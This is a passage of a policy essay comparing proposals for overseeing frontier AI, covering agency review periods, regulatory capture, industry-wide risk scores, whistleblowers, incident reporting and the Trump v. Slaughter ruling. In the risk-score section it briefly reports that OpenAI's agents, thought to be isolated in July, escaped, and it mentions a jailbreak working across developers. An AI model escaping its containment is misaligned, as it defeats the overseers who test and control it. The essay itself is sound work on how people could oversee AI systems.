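The list of violations would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If the NSA discovered a danger that the developer's evaluator had missed, officials would have to argue that the evaluation was inadequate. A lenient evaluator could therefore protect an unsafe model. Anthropic suggests that officials could rate evaluators and assign the top-rated ones at random, but leaves this optional.

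Rasser would instead give the agency a standard 30-day review before release. He argues that any statutory agency would be less prone to capture than a system that depends on which chief executive can call which secretary. He is probably right about emergency decisions. But an agency that reviewed every frontier model would also give companies a permanent target for lobbying, and rivals could lobby it to delay a competitor's release.

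Deadlines could also weaken an AI agency's reviews. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a Food and Drug Administration deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though agency staff disputed the data. An AI agency should be able to extend a review once, with written reasons, so that it doesn't have to approve a model just to meet a deadline.

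### Watching the whole industry

The plans above mostly deal with one model at a time. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) applies ideas from Basel III, the international banking rules agreed after the 2008 crisis, to monitoring dangers that build up across several developers. It focuses on models that developers use internally.

In the first layer, developers and researchers send reports to a government coordinator, who passes them to specialist groups that have already prepared responses. If the same jailbreak works on two developers' models, the coordinator can warn other developers.

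The second layer requires stronger safeguards for riskier models, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. One measure multiplies a model's training computation by scores from 0 to 1 for its autonomy and reach. A model with 100 units of computation, an autonomy score of 0.9 and a reach score of 0.5 would score 45. The same model in a sealed test, with a reach score of 0.02, would score 1.8. OpenAI thought it had isolated its agents in July, so they might have scored low until they escaped. Mehta partly addresses this with a minimum reach score for the most capable models.

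Another measure counts hours of testing, and an hour counts for more if the tester is independent or has better access. An hour with full access to the model's weights counts five times as much as an hour through the public interface. Mehta calls these weightings placeholders and has not tested the system. Mehta also accepts that the numbers could give false assurance, and that a hostile government could inherit the reporting system and use it to coerce developers.

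| Plan | Who decides | Who can overrule | Main protection against capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser's agency | The agency | Courts | Public findings and no industry fees |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, relying on evaluators | Courts, which might have to approve first | Limited grounds for action |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | The secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | Court review |
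| Secure AI Development Act | The developer, after NSA advice | Nobody; the advice is not binding | Disclosure and recusal by board members |
| Mehta's warning system | A government coordinator | Courts, for the main decisions | Published meetings and limits on using data |

### Do the safeguards work?

**Funding.** Rasser puts CAISI's total funding since 2024 at about $30 million and cites an estimate that it needs $84 million a year. Funding a regulator outside the yearly budget would protect it from Congress, but less from a president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump had chosen, declined the next payment.

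**Cooling-off periods.** A ban on lobbying one's old agency is easier to justify than a ban on joining the industry. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, which suggests that clients were paying for access. But a 2015 study of Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers, by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found that those who later joined private firms had generally been tougher in enforcement. A ban on joining the industry would also deter recruits, who are already scarce.

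**Published contacts.** A public record of who called whom, and when, would help investigators test a claim of capture, though there is little evidence that publication changes decisions. The record should include informal messages. In 2025 an EU court ruled against the European Commission for failing to explain plausibly why it could not produce its president's text messages with Pfizer's chief executive.

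**Whistleblowers.** The evidence is stronger here. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the law often lets them share in money the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Most who came forward lost their jobs or suffered in other ways. Anthropic's framework would ban retaliation and contracts that forbid reporting, but it would not reward whistleblowers.

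**Incident reports.** The Kill Switch Act would send reports to the homeland security secretary, and Warner's bill would invite voluntary reports to a Commerce Department agency. A separate bill, described by Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, would send them to the commerce secretary. All these recipients answer to the president. Sending a copy to a state attorney general or a congressional committee would make a report harder to suppress, though technical details of an exploit should go to fewer people.

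Aviation offers a way to encourage candour. Since 1976 pilots have reported mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. California's subpoena to OpenAI suggests that AI needs compulsory reporting as well as voluntary reporting.

**Public evaluators.** A testing body needs a legal right to use models and its own computers to run them. Otherwise a developer can limit what the testers see, as OpenAI did with METR. Rasser would also give the body staff on loan from the NSA and a secure computing centre for classified work.

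### What survives *Trump v. Slaughter*?

Rasser's plan, written less than a month after *Slaughter*, relies partly on fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders. Fixed terms can still discourage dismissals by making them more conspicuous, but they probably cannot prevent them at an agency that blocks models or fines developers.

The ruling matters much less for procedural rules. A new agency head must still obey a statute that requires written reasons, and a judge the president cannot dismiss can still let an order expire.

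| Safeguard | After *Slaughter* | Can a president adopt it without Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from dismissal | Probably invalid for agencies that enforce rules | He can promise restraint, but nobody can enforce it |
| Expiry and court review | Survive | He can date his own orders but cannot set a court's deadline |
| Independent funding | Survives, but a hostile agency head can refuse it | No |
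| Cooling-off periods and contact records | Survive | Yes, for the executive branch |
| Whistleblower rights at developers | Survive | Mostly no, though states can act |
| Compulsory incident reports | Survive | Only within existing powers; states can also act |
| Public evaluators | Survive, but the president controls those in the executive branch | Yes, if developers agree to share their models |

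A president's own rules are easy to undo. In 2017 Trump made his appointees promise not to lobby their old agencies for five years, and he released them from the promise on his last night in office in January 2021.

Congress could start with the annual defence bill, which it almost always passes. Lau and colleagues report that the House version included a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents, with whistleblower protections. The programme would cover the Pentagon rather than all developers, but it would let officials test a reporting system before Congress agreed on who may shut down a model.
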